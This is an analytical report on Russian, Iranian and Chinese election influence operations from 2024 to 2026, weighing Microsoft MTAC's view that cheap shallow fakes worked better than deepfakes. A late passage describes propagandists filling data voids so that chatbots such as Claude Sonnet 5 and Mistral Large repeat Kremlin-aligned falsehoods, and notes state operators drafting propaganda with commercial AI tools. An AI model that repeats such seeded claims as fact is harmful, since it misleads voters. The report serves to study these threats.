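2. Websites that seem to have nothing to do with each other report the accusation. Some are based in the Middle East and Africa, while others have American-sounding names, such as DC Weekly and the misspelt Miami Chronical.
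3. Russian officials, expatriates and sympathisers pass the reports on.
4. After days or weeks, Americans repost the story, probably without knowing where it came from.

In 2016, stories often started openly with RT and Sputnik, but here the state's own people come in late, so they seem to be repeating someone else's reporting. None of the four steps requires AI, because a performer and a set of websites are enough.

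The group first focused on Ukraine, then turned to the American election in late April. One of its videos showed men dressed as Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) described others in which fake witnesses claimed that the CIA had ordered a troll farm in Kyiv to disrupt the vote or that the FBI had wiretapped Trump's home.

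Other Russian groups did experiment with AI. In June 2024 Microsoft reported that Storm-1679 had made a feature-length film attacking the International Olympic Committee, narrated by an AI imitation of Tom Cruise's voice. AI provided the voice for free, but people still had to write and edit the film. By August MTAC had concluded that the group's repeated use of AI around the Paris Games had "little effect". Volga Flood, which runs the pro-war blogging operation Rybar, released a 30-second AI video of immigrant zombies massing at the southern US border. That video also had little or no impact.

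After Biden left the race in July, the Russian groups took several weeks to find material on Kamala Harris. Then Storm-1516 released two staged videos. One showed supposed Harris supporters attacking someone at a Trump rally, and it drew millions of views. In the other, a performer claimed that Harris had paralysed a girl in a hit-and-run in 2011. The group published the second story through a website posing as a San Francisco news outlet, which it had set up days before. US intelligence confirmed in September that the hit-and-run video was Russian and staged.

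In September the Russians also tried a deepfake of Harris, which MTAC described in Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024). AI-generated audio made her appear to say that Trump could not "even die with dignity", a reference to the attempts on his life. The clip got tens of thousands of views on X after an RT correspondent posted it. The staged hit-and-run story had received millions of impressions, which count the times a post appears on a screen. Views and impressions are different measures, and the stories differed in more than their use of AI, so comparing them can't show how much the technology mattered.

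On 25 September, Storm-1516 posted an interview with a fake park ranger who accused Harris of killing an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. Microsoft called the video scripted and unconvincing, but thought the group was skilled at building a trail of apparent evidence around a story. In this case, a website reported on the interview, and an RT correspondent then linked to that report.

In the most viewed case, a video that appeared on 16 October showed a man accusing Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexually assaulting him at school. It received nearly 5 million views on X in less than 24 hours. MTAC attributed it to Storm-1516 with only moderate confidence. The video showed signs of manipulation, but researchers disagreed about what kind and how much, so it can't safely be counted as a success with or without AI.

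MTAC also inferred that the top of the Kremlin was directing the Russian groups, because it had seen all of them turn on the Democratic candidate in the last 90 days of three presidential elections in a row. The timing is weak evidence, since Harris entered the race in July and anyone who wanted to hurt the Democrats would have switched to her at about the same time, with or without instructions. The evidence was better for one group, Ruza Flood, also known as Doppelganger. In September, the US Justice Department published material on the group's backing from the Presidential Administration and the role of ANO Dialog, a Russian state organisation, which agreed with links Microsoft had already seen.

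*Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) reported in October that researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups returning to tactics from earlier elections.

### Iran

Iran specialised in combining hacking with propaganda. In February 2024 Microsoft reported that Iranian hackers had broken into streaming television services in the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere in December 2023 and broadcast a fake news programme about the war in Gaza, with an apparently AI-generated anchor. The programme reached viewers because the hackers had taken over a channel people were already watching, so a human presenter would have reached just as many.

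AI did more of the routine work on a group of fake news sites that MTAC named Storm-2035. In August 2024 Microsoft described four of the sites, all aimed at Americans. They were part of a campaign that had run since at least 2020 and also published in French, Spanish and Arabic. One site, Nio Thinker, targeted liberals and called Trump an "opioid-pilled elephant in the MAGA china shop". Another, Savannah Time, claimed to be a trusted conservative source in Savannah, Georgia.

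The operators stole articles from American publications and probably used AI tools to reword them and to write headlines and search keywords. Rewording makes the theft harder to find by searching for a copied sentence, and the keywords attract readers from search engines. MTAC based this assessment on the pages' source code and signs in the text. It did not publish the details, as GZERO Media's *How Iran is messing with the US election* pointed out, though a reader could compare the articles with the originals. Recorded Future's *Malign Influence Threats Mount Ahead of US 2024 Elections* (2024) also reported, four days later, that foreign operators were using AI to plagiarise legitimate news.

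A week after Microsoft's report, OpenAI blocked a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that the operators had used to write articles and social media posts (Paganini, 2024, *OpenAI dismantled an Iranian influence operation targeting the U.S. presidential election*). OpenAI found that the operation had not reached a wide audience, and MTAC had seen no significant promotion of the sites on social media. Al-Monitor (2024) noted that the New York Times later identified another site in the operation, Westland Sun. The operators continued without the ChatGPT accounts, and in October each outlet was still publishing around eight articles a week.

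Iran's most consequential operation in 2024 did not need AI. In June, hackers from the intelligence unit of the Revolutionary Guards took over the email account of a former senior adviser and used it to write to a high-ranking official on a presidential campaign. The message looked like a forwarded email and contained a link that passed through a domain the hackers controlled before reaching the expected page. The hackers relied on trust in a known sender, so they did not have to fake anyone's voice or face.

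Microsoft did not name the campaign, but Trump's campaign soon said Iran had hacked it, and US intelligence agencies agreed. In September the agencies added that the hackers had sent stolen material to news organisations and to people then associated with Biden's campaign. The Justice Department indicted three members of the Revolutionary Guards on 27 September.

### The three states compared

MTAC chose which posts to measure, and reported views for some, impressions for others and only a general description for the rest. The last column therefore gives a rough idea of scale but can't be used as a ranking.

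| State | Main purpose | Use of AI | Reach that Microsoft reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Discredit the US government, weaken Beijing's critics in Congress and oppose Taiwan's governing party | Images, memes, news anchors and probably a cloned voice | Hundreds of thousands of views for some Storm-1852 videos; virtually no real engagement for the campaign against Blackburn |
| Russia | Reduce US support for Ukraine and damage the Democratic candidate | Imitated voices and short videos, though most campaigns relied on performers, editing and false logos | Tens of thousands of views for the Harris deepfake; millions for staged videos; nearly 5 million for the Walz video, where the role of AI is uncertain |
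| Iran | Deepen divisions, weaken trust in elections and obtain material from campaigns | Reworded articles, headlines and a news anchor | No significant social media promotion of the false news sites by August 2024 |

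## Watts's 2024 judgement that small fakes work better than deepfakes

In Microsoft's election report of 17 April 2024, MTAC analysts wrote that the fear of polished deepfake videos deceiving or confusing whole populations "has not borne out". AI content from states had rarely reached many people and had deceived an audience in only a few cases. People mostly shared simple forgeries of a kind that propagandists had used for a decade. False stories under a real news outlet's logo, a common Russian tactic, drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video the team had assessed. Analysts call such simple manipulations, which need little or no AI, shallow fakes.

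Watts had said much the same shortly before, at an event held by the Aspen Institute and Columbia University. The Register quoted his forecast for the year's fakes: "Some will be deep. Most will be shallow." He thought the simplest fakes would spread furthest. He said that Russian groups had recently got "millions of shares" by putting a real news organisation's logo on a picture.

MTAC published no figures for its comparison and did not list the videos or forgeries it compared. This matters because a group that releases hundreds of logo forgeries and a handful of synthetic videos will probably have its biggest success with a forgery, even if a typical forgery does no better than a typical video.

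### The five conditions

The analysts did not dismiss AI. They set out five conditions under which a fake made with it was more likely to succeed.

Watts and his colleagues at the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) thought AI-enhanced content, which is real material with a small AI-made part added, worked better than wholly AI-generated content. Deepfake videos of Vladimir Putin and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had become routine, and people usually exposed them quickly because nearly everything on the screen was false and any of it could look wrong. If a propagandist lays a few seconds of cloned speech over real footage, a fact-checker who traces the footage will find that it is real. This is also cheaper than faking the whole video. At the Columbia event, Watts described the method as "real, a little bit of fake, and then real". MTAC named no campaign that had succeeded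 this way, and the Russian film with the imitated Tom Cruise voice, which came close to this method, had little effect.

Audio had also fooled people more often than video. Cloning a voice takes less data and computing power than faking a video, and a listener has no face, gestures or background to check. MTAC's example was a recording from Slovakia of two voices that sounded like the politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová. It dates from the parliamentary election of September 2023, which the analysts mistakenly called a presidential election. Šimečka's party lost, though nobody has shown that the recording was the reason.

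The setting also mattered, because on a public platform one person who remembers the original clip can tell everyone else, while someone who gets a phone call or a direct message has to judge alone. Watts cited the robocalls of January 2024, in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. An American political consultant, not a foreign state, had ordered those calls. But the Slovak recording spread on Facebook, so fake audio can also work in public.

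MTAC used "private" to mean the place where the audience encounters the fake. The Register took Watts to mean the place where the fake seems to have been filmed, such as a politician's office rather than a rally. That reading is also sensible, because people can compare a fake set at a rally with other recordings of the event.

The fourth condition was a crisis, when people are frightened and reporters have not yet established the facts. MTAC expected well-staffed "Advanced Persistent Manipulators", Watts's term from 2019, to exploit such moments with AI. Its example, the Chinese campaign about the Maui wildfires, is a poor one because Microsoft had found little sign that this content changed anyone's mind. The false Incirlik story of 2016, which did not need AI, is a better example.

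Finally, MTAC thought fakes of little-known people were more dangerous than fakes of famous ones. American voters had seen hundreds or thousands of videos of the presidential candidates and would notice an odd gesture, but few would know how a local election worker talks. This was a forecast, and the analysts gave no example. But Russian groups had already exploited the same weakness without AI by hiring performers to play unknown witnesses. Researchers at Clemson University described another version in Lawfare, a staged video from October 2024 that they attributed to Storm-1516. The men in it wore masks and uniforms without unit markings, and there were no landmarks to identify the location.

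Nearly all of these conditions work by giving the audience less to check, while a crisis gives it less time. The examples combine several conditions, so it is harder to say how much each one matters. The Slovak fake was an audio recording released days before a vote, in a language few outsiders speak. The robocalls were audio and private, but they imitated one of the most familiar voices in America, which should have made them fail.

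### Watts's account in September 2024

Watts returned to the subject at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in early September. By then, MTAC had logged hundreds of cases of states using AI over 14 months. According to Breaking Defense's *Deepfakes deepfail*, he said that every Russian group his team followed had tried deepfakes and then "moved back to bread and butter, small video manipulations". This is better evidence than the view counts in one respect, because the Russian operators had used both methods and could see their own results when they chose the small manipulations. They had not quite given up on deepfakes, since one of Kamala Harris appeared later that month.

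Watts thought people overlooked the most valuable use of large language models: producing more foreign-language material, mostly text with some voice-over. China had more AI tools than Russia but fewer people who had lived abroad, and its operators "always struggle with cultural context". A model could fix their grammar, but he said he had never seen AI produce a story that stuck.

He also said that audiences in crowds had been "remarkably brilliant" at spotting deepfakes. "It's when they're alone that they tend to get duped," he said, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

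### How strong the case was in 2024

US intelligence officials reached a similar view that month. "Information operations are the threat and AI is an enabler," one told reporters in a briefing covered by The Washington Times (2024). The officials said AI had made parts of these operations faster and better but had not revolutionised them. They said the danger depended on whether foreign actors could get around the restrictions in commercial AI tools without being caught, build advanced models of their own, or get their content to the right people, and that foreign actors were behind on all three.

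*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, July 2025), an academic review of the evidence on AI in recent elections, supports Watts's judgement. Simon and Altay concluded that AI had mattered much less than predicted and less than older influences, such as politicians' own willingness to lie. Their main reason is that mass persuasion rarely works, whatever the tool. Spending on the 2024 US election cycle exceeded $15 billion, but a pooled analysis of 40 field experiments estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. Another team removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

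This supports Watts's doubts about deepfakes but not his claim that small fakes work better. If voters are that hard to move, deepfakes and false stories published under another organisation's logo both probably changed few votes in 2024. Simon and Altay therefore give a reason to doubt that small fakes "work" at all, if working means changing a vote. However, advertisements differ from invented crimes, and a false story about a crime might do more damage than a slogan if people believed it.

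There are four serious objections to MTAC's evidence:

- Views and shares do not measure belief. People share a fake to mock it, and a video with 5 million views may have convinced nobody. MTAC later adopted a broader measure. Microsoft explained in August 2025 that it judges impact by how many people see the content, how politically sensitive the topic and moment are, and how long the content keeps moving between platforms. That is an improvement, but it still leaves out belief.
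- A perfect deepfake would not be in the log, because analysts would take it for a real recording. MTAC can partly answer this. It follows known groups and sees what they post, and a presidential candidate will loudly deny a false recording. A county election clerk might not have anyone to hear the denial.
- MTAC sees least of the private channels where it thinks fakes work best. Outsiders learned of the Biden robocalls because people who received them complained. Neither Watts nor Microsoft could know how many similar fakes nobody reported, so "rarely achieved reach" is a finding about public platforms.
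- Microsoft sells generative AI and gains if people think its misuse does little harm. But it also sells protection against hackers, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. The intelligence agencies had no product to defend and agreed with it, and a year later Microsoft itself published a much more worried account.

### Experiments on detection

Watts's remarks about audiences are the easiest part of his judgement to test in a laboratory. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022, updated January 2024) reports five experiments. In the first, 501 people judged 32 short speeches by Biden and Donald Trump, knowing that half were fake. They were right 57 percent of the time when they read a transcript, 81 percent when they heard only the sound and 86 percent when they watched video with sound, compared with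 50 percent for guessing.

So audio is harder to judge than video, as Watts said, though the gap is only five points. The gap was eight or nine points when more than 41,000 volunteers took the same test online. Fabricated text was by far the hardest to detect, which fits his view of language models. He had also said at the Columbia event that it is hard to get people to pay attention to text.

In a second experiment, with 302 people and fakes made with 2023 software, participants caught 83 percent of the deepfake videos that used a voice actor but only 72 percent of those that used a cloned voice. Cloning the voice was also cheaper than hiring an actor.

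The participants worked alone and did rather well, which counts against the claim that isolated people get duped. But they were looking for fakes, and the speakers were two of the most familiar men in the country. Someone half-listening to a voicemail from a stranger would surely do worse. The experiments did not test crowds. Watts said crowds succeed because somebody recognises the background or remembers the original video. This works only when there is an original to find.

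### What changed in 2025 and 2026

AI use grew quickly after the election. MTAC identified more than 200 pieces of AI content from hostile states in July 2025. Press accounts of Microsoft's chart disagree about the increase from July 2024. AP's *Microsoft* reports that the figure more than doubled, while Zhou (2025), in *Microsoft*, reports that it more than quadrupled. Both put it at over ten times the 2023 level. The chart counts the samples that analysts assessed, so part of the rise could come from analysts searching more closely.

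Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report (2025) also described a new kind of group, "AI-first actors". They were moving "from spectacle to saturation", putting out so much synthetic material that audiences stopped reacting and detection systems could not keep up. Others were making digital copies of trusted news presenters. General Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, told reporters that summer that he was seeing unprecedented speed and scale. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported his remarks alongside leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seemed to be using generative AI for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

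More content need not mean more influence. MTAC itself estimates that about 5 percent of the groups it tracks account for 95 percent of the impact. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by Two Six Technologies, a firm that sells such research, found that covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The median number of languages used by the pro-Russian accounts rose from two to six, probably through AI translation, and the share of their original posts with images more than quadrupled. The typical account in either group still got one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts.

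The study left out throwaway accounts that push a single story, so it would miss much of what a group like Storm-1516 does. Microsoft also looked at more than one platform, so their findings could both be right. But the growth in languages is what Watts had told people to watch.

Watts could also point to a fake Politico story from September 2026 that blamed Europe for a Russian ban on Armenian tomatoes. DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, found that the claim reached 18 languages in 29 hours. It relied on Politico's name and fast translation and didn't need a deepfake.

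The best measurement of reach concerns Storm-1516. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University described their new *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* paper to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Over a year and a half, they followed 11 invented stories about Zelensky's supposed luxury purchases, each containing a word that had rarely appeared in posts about him beforehand. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together until the Russians claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on the firm's jewellery. The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelensky that also contained the story's word, before and after each story came out. In the week after a release, an average of about 8 percent of all posts about him concerned the story.

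That is a remarkable result for a handful of invented stories. It partly answers the objection about views, because it compares the lie with everything else people were saying. But it doesn't measure belief, and it counts a post debunking the Cartier story the same as one repeating it. Linvill thinks belief is the wrong test anyway, because the Russians want to change what people talk about, and politicians may then mistake the talk for public opinion. The 11 stories were well documented, so they were probably among the group's more successful ones.

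The Clemson figure does not separate AI from other methods. In February 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found Storm-1516 still planting stories on bogus news sites and spreading them through anonymous accounts, much as it had in 2024. But Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that a Russian military intelligence unit paid for AI tools to produce the stories. The group turned out stories twice as fast in early 2026 as a year before. If AI did speed up the writing, the choice Watts described in 2024 between AI and "greatest hits" no longer exists, because the Russians are using AI to produce the "greatest hits".

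By contrast, a huge network can include very few accounts that post about the debate it is accused of manipulating. In August 2026 X announced that it had found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reported that 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy. X said only that they "could manipulate" that debate, and TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) noted that many Americans already had the same worries.

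### The 2026 midterms

Celebrity deepfakes returned for the midterms. For weeks before the vote, videos appeared to show celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes blamed Russia, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026). Bond reported that Russian operatives were also inventing claims about candidates and posting under the names of real news outlets. "They're throwing everything out there," Himes said. Russia evidently thought celebrity deepfakes were worth making again, which counts against the idea that it had abandoned them for good, though they may only have become cheap enough to use alongside its other tactics.

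The five conditions do not cover what happens when chatbots repeat a fake's claims, as they did in a case in Texas. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated the falsehoods. Watts had asked which fakes people would believe, but here a chatbot told people who might never have seen the video, and so had no chance to notice the odd lip movements that could have given it away.

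The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on contested subjects that mainstream news had barely covered. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. The researchers chose these subjects for their sparse coverage, so the rate for ordinary questions should be far lower. A model that searches the web for an obscure topic may find only the sites that propagandists built for it. It then has nothing to compare their claims with, like the viewer in MTAC's warning about little-known people. This also makes plain text more valuable to propagandists, because a cheap article that no person reads can still end up in a model's answer.

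### How much depended on the tools of 2024

MTAC had warned in April 2024 that if a sophisticated deepfake appeared before the November election, the tool used to make it had probably "not yet entered the marketplace". Watts similarly said at Billington that even with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, the technology was "mostly not quite there". OpenAI opened Sora to the public that December, a month after the vote. In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which generates video with matching speech.

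Better generators weaken the parts of Watts's argument that relied on visible mistakes. Fully generated video has fewer faults to notice, so AI-enhanced content and audio should have less of an advantage over it. Better generators do much less to help a fake of a famous person in public, because that person can deny it within the hour. They also don't help a frightened person who encounters a fake while alone with a phone and has nobody to ask whether it is real.

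The restrictions on commercial tools have not stopped propagandists from using them either. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) describes Iranian state propagandists using Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former Sputnik editor using it to produce articles. She accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of such work but considers its effect on public opinion an open question.

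Less evidence is available to answer this question than in 2024. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, relied on threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors, which he said offered "a glimpse" of the new tactics. After the federal cutbacks, a deepfake that fooled people in private messages was also less likely to be discovered in 2026 than in 2024.
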